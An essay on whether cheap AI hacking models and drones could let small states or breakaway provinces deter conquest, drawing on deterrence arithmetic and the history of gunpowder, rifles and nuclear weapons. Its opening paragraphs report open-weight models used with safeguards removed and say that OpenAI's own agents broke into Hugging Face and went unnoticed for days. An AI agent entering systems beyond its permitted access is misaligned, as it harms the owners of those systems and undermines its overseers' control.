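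The barrier is often permission rather than ability. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that in OpenAI's own test, its earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of requests for advanced hacking work, while the general model underneath it completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards on. Customers have to prove their identity, accept monitoring and give legal assurances about what they will do. OpenAI would presumably turn away a secessionist movement, and might turn away a small state that Washington disliked.

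Restricting access doesn't always help defenders. The Vanguard USA relays complaints from security researchers that limits on OpenAI's programme leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers before users are protected. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each.

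Michael Horowitz described two possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If armed forces can adapt commercial AI, it should spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak countries. If the important uses come from military research, or need computing power that only the richest countries can buy, those countries will probably extend their lead. By late 2026 there was evidence for both. Anyone could download a good hacking model, but only approved customers could use the best ones.

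The supply of free models also depends on a handful of companies. The leading models in these tests all come from China, and Beijing could order their makers to stop publishing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai has already delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of what the model can do, though only for two weeks. A province could keep any model it had already copied, but if no better ones followed, that copy would find fewer and fewer flaws that the province's enemies had not already fixed.

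### Running it

Running a model is cheap on a small scale. One long attempt at the AI Security Institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At DeepSeek's price, a million dollars would buy about 840,000 attempts. But V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, and many of its attempts would probably fail at the same step.

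These are prices for using other people's servers, and a province might lose access to those as soon as it quarrelled with its capital. It would be safer with its own chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from no more than a year earlier. A group in an ordinary office could therefore run a capable model that no foreign company could switch off, though it would be further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models, which need bigger machines.

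Training a model takes far more computing, but later developers need less of it to reach similar performance. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or one-eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio may be quite different.

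The great powers' advantage in chips and data centres matters most when many copies of an AI have to work at once. A country with 100 times as many chips can run 100 times as many attackers, and can also set far more copies to finding flaws in its own systems. This would be a huge advantage in the battles between swarms that Allen and Husain describe. Having fewer chips matters less to a country that only wants to punish an enemy, since a few successful attacks might be enough if each did terrible damage.

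### Do cheap weapons deter?

Doing terrible damage cheaply is much harder. Hackers cut the power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by working the switches by hand. A modern AI could attack many more places at once, but a few hours without electricity are unlikely to make a government give up a province it badly wants. A deadly pathogen might be frightening enough, but it could spread back to the people who released it, which makes the threat harder to believe.

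Drones have a better record. The Center for War/Peace Studies' *Offense Without Limits* (2025) argues that a $20,000 drone can destroy a $2 million defence system, and that such weapons are ending the deterrence that kept the nuclear powers at peace. It offers little evidence beyond cost comparisons like this one. The Ukrainian and Israeli operations of June 2025 are a better test because they were among the most successful cheap drone attacks so far.

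On 1 June, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with 117 drones hidden in lorries. Each drone reportedly cost between several hundred and a few thousand dollars, so together they probably cost less than half a million. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage, but American officials thought about 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. Even by the American estimate, the attack achieved a great deal for its cost, because Russia no longer builds some of these bombers.

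The price of the drones does not include most of what the operation required, such as about a year and a half of preparation by the security service. In Israel's operation on 13 June, about 200 aircraft followed the drones. Israel has not published the cost of its drones, but a small group could not have bought the rest of either operation at any price.

Neither attack frightened its victim into stopping. Five nights after the Ukrainian raid, Russia launched more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine, and carried on with the war. Even by Ukraine's estimate, the raid cost Russia less than 7 per cent of its annual military spending, which was well over $100 billion. Iran answered Israel with more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones over 12 days, killing about 30 people in Israel, but Israel kept bombing until a ceasefire. Iran had built its missile force largely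 to deter such an attack, and it is far richer and more populous than most provinces that want independence.

A cheap weapon can still fail to deter, because the expected damage, p × D, must exceed the invader's gain, G. Suppose a successful raid does damage of 2, costs almost nothing and is 90 per cent certain to follow an invasion, and the invader values the territory at 10. The expected damage is only 1.8. The defender would need to threaten six such raids, and after the first the enemy would start searching lorries to stop the others. Ukraine mainly wanted to destroy bombers that were attacking its cities, which was worth doing whether or not it influenced Russia's leaders.

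The raid also showed the limits of nuclear weapons, a much stronger deterrent. Russia's thousands of warheads did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian aircraft, some of which could carry nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had little to gain from restraint. All this evidence comes from wars that happened, so it can't show how many attacks the fear of drones has prevented.

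### Surviving the first strike

A state whose deterrent relies on surprise must tell its enemies enough to frighten them, but not enough to let them find it. Nuclear powers solve this with submarines, which their enemies know about but can't find. A small state has less room to hide things. All of its territory may be within range of its enemy's drones, and if it broke away from a larger state, its former government may have built its roads, telephone network and power stations.

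The state can easily protect the model by keeping copies abroad, but chips, launch sites and the people who give the orders would be harder to protect. Suppose the state hides its drones in 20 places and the enemy has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one place survives is 88 per cent. But on average only a tenth of the drones would be left, so the state would have to buy ten times as many as it needed to do the damage it threatened. One informer with a list of addresses could also give away all 20 places.

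Hackers can prepare by breaking into an enemy's networks in peacetime and leaving hidden programs behind. These programs might survive an attack on the small state, but the enemy might find and remove them at any time, perhaps without the small state knowing. Its leaders could then be counting on a deterrent that no longer existed.

A small state could also hide drones inside its enemy's territory in advance, as Ukraine did in Russia. Like submarines, those drones would have survived the complete destruction of Kyiv. But by most accounts their operators controlled them over Russian mobile networks, which Russia can switch off, and drones hidden for years would need someone to maintain their batteries. If a neighbour discovered hundreds of armed drones near its cities in peacetime, it would probably see them as preparation for an attack, so hiding them could provoke the war they were meant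 to prevent.

Making the deterrent able to survive an attack is therefore likely to be the largest cost, and cheaper AI does little to reduce it. A rich country with loyal armed forces, remote territory or bases in a friendly country could perhaps manage it. A province where the national government still runs the police and telephones would find it far harder, even with an excellent AI model.

### Knowing whom to punish

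So far p has covered both identifying the attacker and deciding to hit back. It helps to separate the two. Let a be the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker, and let p be the chance that it then retaliates. An attacker holds back if

a × p × D > G

If p is 0.9, D is 100 and G is 10, the break-even value of a is about 0.11. When a is 0.9, the expected loss is 81 and deterrence holds easily. When a is 0.1, the expected loss is 9 and deterrence fails, even though the victim has the same weapons and is just as willing to use them.

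The value of *a* falls as the number of possible attackers rises, because the same clue points less clearly at any one of them. Suppose a clue is nine times as likely to implicate the real attacker as any particular innocent suspect, and the victim initially considers all suspects equally likely. With two suspects, the victim should be 90 per cent sure that the one implicated is guilty. With ten it should be 50 per cent sure, and with 82 only 10 per cent. If *a* equals this confidence, deterrence in the example fails once there are more than 73 suspects. A cautious government that refused to retaliate unless it was 80 per cent sure would hold back once there were four.

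Open-weight models make attackers even harder to identify. The owner of a closed model can search its records for whoever used the model in an attack. If 50 governments and gangs have downloaded the same open-weight model, its behavior may identify the model but not the user, who can run it on private machines that nobody else monitors. Even the owner of a closed model may be slow to discover that it was used in an attack. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

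Punishing the wrong suspect also weakens deterrence, because a government that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to hold back. Let b be the chance that a government would be identified as the attacker, and punished, if it had done nothing. It holds back only if (a − b) × p × D > G. With a at 0.2 and b at 0, the expected loss is 18, which is enough to deter it. With b at 0.1, attacking adds only 9 to what the government already expects to lose, so it attacks. Frequent mistakes would also tempt third parties to stage attacks in someone else's name to set two enemies against each other.

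But a government that wants territory cannot stay anonymous for long, because it has to send in troops or officials. So a is close to 1 for the attack that a breakaway province fears most, an attempt by its old capital to retake it. Ukraine and Israel also quickly made it known that they were behind their June operations. Investigators can rule out most suspects for lack of a motive, and AI can help them sift the evidence. Poor attribution is therefore more likely to encourage sabotage and extortion than conquest.

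The exception is an anonymous attack that prepares for an open one. If somebody wrecked a province's deterrent without leaving a trace, the province would have little left to threaten when troops crossed the border a month later. It would probably guess correctly who was responsible, but by then it could do little in response.

### Would a hundred deterrents keep the peace?

Suppose that many small units do get deterrents, and that these work well. If there are m pairs of rivals and each pair has a chance r of going to war in any year, the chance of at least one war that year is

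1 − (1 − r)^m

This assumes that each pair's risk is independent of the others'. With r at 0.1 per cent, or one war per pair in a thousand years, the results are:

| World | Rival pairs | Chance of a war somewhere in a year | Chance that a given unit is at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 units, all rivals | 36 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 100 units, all rivals | 4,950 | 99% | 9.4% |
| 100 units, six rivals each | 300 | 26% | 0.6% |

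Most pairs of countries have no quarrel, so in a world of 100 units it is more realistic to assume that each has six rivals than that all are rivals. A war would then break out somewhere about once every three or four years, compared with about once in 28 years among the nine. If all 100 were rivals, there would be about five wars a year.

For people living in these units, though, the world of 100 would be slightly safer, because their own country would have six rivals instead of eight. A war would also involve two small populations instead of two large ones. Which comparison matters depends on whether the damage stays within the countries at war. It mostly does if two small states fight with drones, but if they use pathogens or software that spreads by itself, everyone shares the risk of each war, and a 26 per cent chance of one each year is intolerable.

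Independence is a strong assumption, because one war might draw in the neighbours, and a flaw in widely used military software might cause trouble for dozens of pairs in the same week. Wars would then cluster, leaving more years with no war and some years with many. The average would still be 0.3 wars a year in the world of 300 pairs, as long as each pair's overall risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year.

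If the 100 units formed ten alliances of ten and fought only as whole alliances, there would be only 45 pairs, and the yearly chance of a war would fall to about 4 per cent. But each war would involve 20 units instead of two, so a given unit's chance of being at war would be 0.9 per cent, higher than if it stood alone with six rivals. An alliance might offset this by discouraging attacks, which would lower r. Its members would also have to agree on when to fight, and would lose some of the independence they had wanted a deterrent to protect.

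The risk for each pair matters at least as much as the number of pairs. The risk, r, would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.012 per cent for 100 units with six rivals each to have no more wars than the nine. It is more likely to rise, at least at first, because a new deterrent that might not survive a first strike gives its owner a reason to use it early and its enemies a reason to destroy it. The smallest units would find it hardest to pay for a deterrent more likely to survive.

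## What earlier weapons did to the number and size of states

Hyperwar hasn't happened, so nobody can observe its effect on borders. The history of cannon, rifles and nuclear bombs offers some evidence.

### Herz and the hard shell

The political scientist John Herz thought sovereignty depended on a "hard shell" of defences, which kept outsiders from penetrating a territory and so gave its ruler exclusive authority there (Stirk 2005, *John H. Herz*). Herz took the idea from the philosopher Leibniz, who thought a ruler was sovereign if he could make his subjects obey and nobody could make him obey except by going to war. By this test, a prince who had to let a more powerful ruler keep troops in his country did not really rule it.

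On this view, a state has to be big enough to defend itself. Herz (1957), in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, pointed out that the League of Nations turned down Liechtenstein partly because it was too small to do so. The United Nations, by contrast, paid hardly any attention to whether its members could defend themselves, and it admitted Liechtenstein in 1990.

Herz argued in 1957 that nuclear weapons had breached the defended borders that once protected states. Blockades, propaganda and bombers had already weakened those defenses, but the hydrogen bomb made them irrelevant. He noted that Benjamin Franklin had foreseen something like this in 1783, when he watched a balloon rise over Paris and imagined ten thousand soldiers descending from the clouds before anyone could gather an army to meet them. Herz thought that if a state could no longer protect the people inside it, its whole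 purpose was in doubt.

Waltz and Jervis later argued that fear of retaliation protects a country better than walls did. Herz had already doubted this. Each side has to guess what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first side to do, and so on without end. He didn't think anyone could calculate sanely on that basis, least of all with more than two countries involved.

Eleven years later, in *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back part of his argument and, according to Stirk, called the earlier article somewhat rash. He now saw signs of a "new territoriality", partly because long-range missiles had made foreign bases less important. In the 1950s the superpowers had kept bases and garrisons on their allies' soil, but they could launch intercontinental missiles from their own territory. By Leibniz's test, a country that no longer has to accept foreign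 troops has regained some sovereignty, even though the missiles can still destroy it.

Herz feared that it might be almost too late for this recovery, and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than world government. He also doubted that many of the states emerging from the European empires could survive.

His change of mind is a reason to doubt that penetrable borders will end the state. The New Atlantis argues that drones remove the protection of distance, which helped Russia defeat Napoleon. Missiles with hydrogen bombs had removed it far more completely by about 1960, yet governments continued to rule their territory.

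### Cannon, fortresses and taxes

Gunpowder is the best-known case of a weapon changing the size of states. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973), the economic historian Richard Bean attributed much of the change to war. By the middle of the 15th century, cannon could knock down the high, thin walls of a castle in days or weeks, so a local lord could no longer defy the king from behind them. Most lords couldn't afford the siege guns and large infantry armies that kings could.

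Engineers responded to cannon by building low, thick walls with angled bastions, which could withstand bombardment but were very expensive. According to the historian Geoffrey Parker, the republic of Siena began to fortify itself this way in the 1550s, but the fortifications were unfinished when an army arrived, and Siena had no money left to hire enough soldiers. It surrendered in 1555 and soon became part of the Florentine state.

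Geometry also favours large states. A square country with four times the area of another has a border only twice as long, so at the same population density each taxpayer pays for half as much border. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, gunpowder raised the fixed cost of being a country, which lowered the best number of countries.

Tilly's own account, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), focuses more on how rulers paid for weapons than on the weapons themselves. Rulers needed taxes to raise armies, and to collect taxes they needed officials, courts and agreements with the people who had money. Russia's rulers taxed peasants heavily, while Venice and the Dutch Republic borrowed from merchants. The Dutch had fewer than two million people, but they had good credit, and dozens of their towns had modern walls of the kind that had ruined Siena. Both helped them hold out against Spain,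 the strongest power in Europe, for most of 80 years and become independent.

Others doubt that war explains the change at all. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), Scott Abramson uses data on all European states from 1100 to 1790 and finds that small ones went on thriving long after cannon arrived. He looks to economics for an explanation. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), Hendrik Spruyt argues that kings offered merchants common coinage, weights and courts, and that sovereign states preferred to deal with others like themselves. The Hanseatic League of trading towns had money and ships, but it had no clear borders and couldn't make its members keep their agreements.

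The timing supports those who doubt that siege guns eliminated small states. Germany still had about 300 small states in the late 18th century, more than 300 years after siege guns became effective. Napoleon and his German allies abolished most of them within a few years, and the peace settlement of 1815 left 39. His armies had better guns than those of 1500, but differed mainly in their size and in what they were willing to do. Before Napoleon, the great powers had let many small states survive because these states were useful as buffers or because a rival would have objected to their conquest.

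Gunpowder therefore probably made very small states harder to defend but did not determine how many states there would be. If hyperwar forces need enormous data centres and factories, the comparison suggests that rich small states could hold out for a long time, as the Dutch did, and that poor ones would need protectors.

### Did cheap rifles spread power?

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay from October 1945, that weapons that are expensive or hard to make generally concentrate power, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He thought muskets had made the American and French revolutions possible, and that rifles had let the Boers, Bulgarians and Ethiopians fight for their independence. He expected the atomic bomb, which only a few countries could afford, to produce two or three huge states that nobody could overthrow. If the bomb had been as cheap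 as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he wrote, it might have led to barbarism, but it might also have ended national sovereignty and the police state.

The hope that cheap weapons can deter attack rests on Orwell's rule, but the history of rifles doesn't support it very well. In the half-century after fast-loading rifles began to spread in the 1860s, Germany and Italy completed their unification and Europeans conquered almost all of Africa. Ethiopia bought rifles by the tens of thousands and beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, so rifles could save a state that already had a government and a large army. But the Boers had excellent German rifles, won several early battles and still lost their two republics in 1902, because Britain was willing to send more than 400,000 troops. New states did appear in the Balkans, though usually after a great power had intervened on their side.

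After 1945 the same empires gave up their colonies, often to movements at least as outgunned as Africans had been in 1890, and sometimes to movements with hardly any weapons, so the rifle can't explain both conquest and decolonisation. Britain and France had become less willing to pay for an empire, and their subjects were better organised and had more foreign support.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, repeats a related story about democracy, in which armoured horsemen favoured aristocrats and guns later favoured whoever could mobilise the most people. One reader objected that pikemen, archers and gunners had convincingly beaten cavalry by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Another thought that soldiers win political rights when they are skilled and hard to replace, like the trained lower-class rowers Athens depended on. On that view, a weapon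 that any peasant can use might not help peasants.

These arguments are about who rules a state rather than how large it is. Power can spread to more people within a state even as the state expands. The French Revolution, for example, gave ordinary people more power and made France better at conquering its neighbours.

The essay predicts that smart weapons will weaken whatever link there was, because robots might carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. A government could then hold a region whose people hated their rulers. One critic replied that no number of robots could secure a mine among people determined to wreck it, unless the government was prepared to kill or expel them. If robots can hold a rebellious province cheaply, a large state has less reason to let it secede.

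### More states and fewer conquests

Orwell was right that few countries would have the bomb, since only nine have it now, but he was wrong about the number of states. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has had 193 since South Sudan joined in 2011. Some countries that joined after 1945, such as Sweden and Italy, were already states then, but by any count the number of states has more than doubled.

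Most of the new states came from the end of European empires, and 17 African countries became independent in 1960 alone. Nuclear weapons had little to do with their independence. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and France in 1960, and both lost nearly all their colonies anyway, as did Portugal, which had no bomb.

Conquest became rarer over the same period. Holsti (2000), in *The Paradoxes of Territoriality as an International Institution*, reports a count by Robert Jackson and Mark Zacher of wars and smaller armed conflicts over territory. Of the 115 between 1648 and 1945, 93 (81 per cent) changed a border, compared with only eight of the 34 between 1945 and 1997. The rate fell from about one change every three years to one every six or seven. The real decline was steeper, because the later count covers many more states and the earlier one leaves out conflicts outside Europe before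 1919.

Whole states also became much less likely to disappear by force. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal wrote in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that a state disappeared about every three years between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as today. If each state had faced the same risk since, about 80 would have disappeared, but conquest has removed very few. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but lost it seven months later. Other states have ended by merging, as East Germany did in 1990, or by breaking up, as Yugoslavia did soon after.

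### What else stopped conquest?

Nuclear weapons arrived at the start of this calmer period, but several other things changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the calm they caused.

Holsti stresses a change in how people thought about land. Into the early 19th century, European rulers treated provinces much like real estate that they could sell, swap or divide among themselves. A French peasant in 1750 might not have cared which king owned the next valley. During the 19th century, nationalists taught people to see territory as the home of a nation. The French accepted the loss of Napoleon's conquests in 1815 fairly calmly, but they regarded the loss of Alsace and Lorraine in 1871 as a humiliation they had to reverse. Conquest became less attractive because the conquered population would never accept its new rulers.

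Governments made rules against conquest before the atomic bomb existed, so the bomb didn't create the norm. The League of Nations' founding treaty prohibited taking territory by force, a 1928 pact renounced war, and from 1931 the United States refused to recognise Japan's conquests in China. But Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union then ignored the norm. It took hold only after 1945, when the victors were far stronger than anyone else and the United States had an economic interest in stable borders.

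Fazal's work suggests a way to tell whether governments avoided conquest because of a norm against it or because they feared nuclear war. Fear of nuclear war should also have kept them from invading countries to replace their leaders, which can be just as provocative. Yet the Soviet Union did this in Afghanistan in 1979, and the United States did it in Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 2003. Neither power annexed the territory it invaded. A norm against taking land explains this better than fear of nuclear war does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because none of the three invaded countries had nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally likely to fight for it.

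The same norm limited fragmentation. In 1960 the United Nations declared that nobody should break up a colony on its way to independence, and African governments later agreed to keep the borders that Europeans had drawn. Holsti explains that the "people" entitled to a state were therefore whoever lived inside a colony, however many languages they spoke. Katanga tried to leave the Congo in 1960, and Biafra tried to leave Nigeria in 1967. Both had armed forces and valuable minerals or oil, but almost nobody recognised them, and both failed. A province with a cheap deterrent might hold off an army and still not be recognised as a state.

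Trade and military protection also helped small states. Since the late 1940s governments have cut tariffs, so a small country can sell abroad instead of relying on a large home market, and a rich country can buy oil or ore without conquering the place it comes from. Trade alone can't explain this, because it was also flourishing in 1914, when the First World War began. The effect of protection is easier to see. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and American troops have helped to defend South Korea since 1950.

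Some security guarantees relied on nuclear weapons, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The American promise to defend West Germany, for example, rested partly on the bomb. Protectors could also control the states they protected. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and ended reforms in Czechoslovakia in 1968, but both countries kept their borders and their seats at the United Nations. They therefore count as surviving states, though they would have failed Leibniz's test.

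Nuclear deterrence probably mattered most between the great powers, where a war could have redrawn borders worldwide. It explains the survival of smaller states, such as Uruguay, much less well.

### Two small nuclear states

Israel and North Korea are the best available examples of small countries with their own nuclear deterrent. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most experts think it built its first ones around 1967. Egypt and Syria attacked anyway in October 1973, invading the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured six years earlier. Egypt planned only to cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of land on the other side.

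Nuclear deterrence may not explain why Israel's homeland was spared when the land it occupied was attacked. Egypt's troops also had to stay near the canal because their anti-aircraft missiles couldn't protect them further on, and Israel had survived wars in 1948 and 1967 without a usable arsenal. Since then, Iraq, Iran and several armed groups have fired missiles and rockets at Israeli cities, and Hamas killed about 1,200 people in a single day in October 2023. The bomb may have discouraged attempts to destroy Israel, but it hasn't stopped attacks. Nor does it help settle who should govern the West Bank, where Israelis and Palestinians live side by side.

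North Korea survived for 53 years after the Korean War without a nuclear bomb, which it first tested in 2006. It had a treaty with China and a great deal of artillery close to Seoul, the South Korean capital, about 50 kilometres from the border. When the American government considered bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994, the death and destruction that a war would probably bring to South Korea were a strong reason not to. This may be the best evidence that a small country can deter a superpower without the most advanced weapons. But North Korea spent a huge share of its income on keeping about a million people in uniform, and few other small states have such a rich target so near.

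The bomb has probably made North Korea safer still. Its government sees a warning against disarming in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011. But Gaddafi never had a bomb, and he fell because his people rose against him. Nuclear weapons might have kept NATO out without ending the revolt. North Korea's government had already guarded against revolt in the 1990s, when informers, prison camps and a loyal army kept it in power through a famine that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

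Both countries had sovereign governments and armies, and had worked in secret for years, before they had a weapon, so neither case shows that a province could do the same.

### The break-up of a nuclear superpower

The Soviet Union had about 30,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up into 15 states in 1991, but they were useless against secession. When Lithuania declared its independence in 1990, Moscow tried an economic blockade and then sent troops, who killed 14 people in Vilnius in January 1991. A threat to drop a nuclear bomb on a city that Moscow claimed as its own, and where its own soldiers were stationed, would not have been credible. In the inequality p × D > G, the probability p was therefore zero, however great the damage D would have been.

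The Soviet nuclear arsenal may still have kept foreign armies out. When the Russian Empire collapsed after 1917, Germany, Poland, Japan, Britain and others all sent armies onto its territory. No country did so when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Deterrence could explain the difference, but the earlier collapse came in the middle of a world war, while in 1991 Western governments mostly wanted a calm transition and did not seek Russian land.

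Nuclear weapons could have made the Soviet break-up easier. Russia's rulers had long wanted a wide belt of territory between Moscow and any invader. A country that can destroy an invader needs that belt less, so its leaders can give it up more readily. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, too, a safer world makes large countries less necessary. But nuclear weapons can only have been a minor cause beside a failing economy, national movements in the republics and Mikhail Gorbachev's reluctance to use force on a large scale. When Chechnya tried to leave Russia itself, Boris Yeltsin and then Vladimir Putin sent in the army, which eventually crushed the attempt with artillery and infantry. Moscow had nuclear weapons in both cases, but its leaders were prepared to fight harder to keep Chechnya.

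Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became independent with Soviet long-range nuclear weapons on their soil: about 1,900 warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 80 in Belarus. But the weapons weren't the reason they became independent. None of the 14 republics that left Russia had such missiles or bombers under its control, and all 14 became independent at about the same time because Moscow had lost the will to hold them.

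Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had all given up their Soviet nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in Budapest in 1994 to respect their borders, but not to fight for them. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine by annexing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full invasion in 2022. It hasn't invaded Kazakhstan or Belarus, so disarmament alone doesn't bring on an attack. But Belarus has kept the peace partly by accepting Russian troops and, since 2023, according to both governments, Russian nuclear weapons, which would make its sovereignty doubtful by Leibniz's standard.

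In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the political scientist John Mearsheimer warned that Ukraine couldn't defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and that nobody else would guarantee its safety. If Ukraine had had a reliable nuclear force in 2022, Russia would very probably not have marched on Kyiv.

Ukraine never had a nuclear deterrent of its own. Officers in Moscow controlled the launch codes for the missiles on its territory, which Soviet engineers had built to reach America rather than nearby targets. Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to turn them into a deterrent, during an economic collapse and while both Russia and the United States pressed it to stop. Russia might have attacked before Ukraine finished. A province that tried to build a hyperwar deterrent would face the same risk, with less foreign support and without Ukraine's recognised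 borders.

Even a finished nuclear arsenal might not have saved Crimea for Ukraine. In 2014 soldiers without insignia took over the peninsula in a few weeks, firing few shots, with help from local politicians and Ukrainian officers who changed sides. Moscow denied that the soldiers were Russian. Kyiv's new government would have had to threaten nuclear war over men it couldn't officially identify, on land where many people welcomed them. Russia's own arsenal helped it by giving NATO a strong reason to send Ukraine weapons instead of troops.
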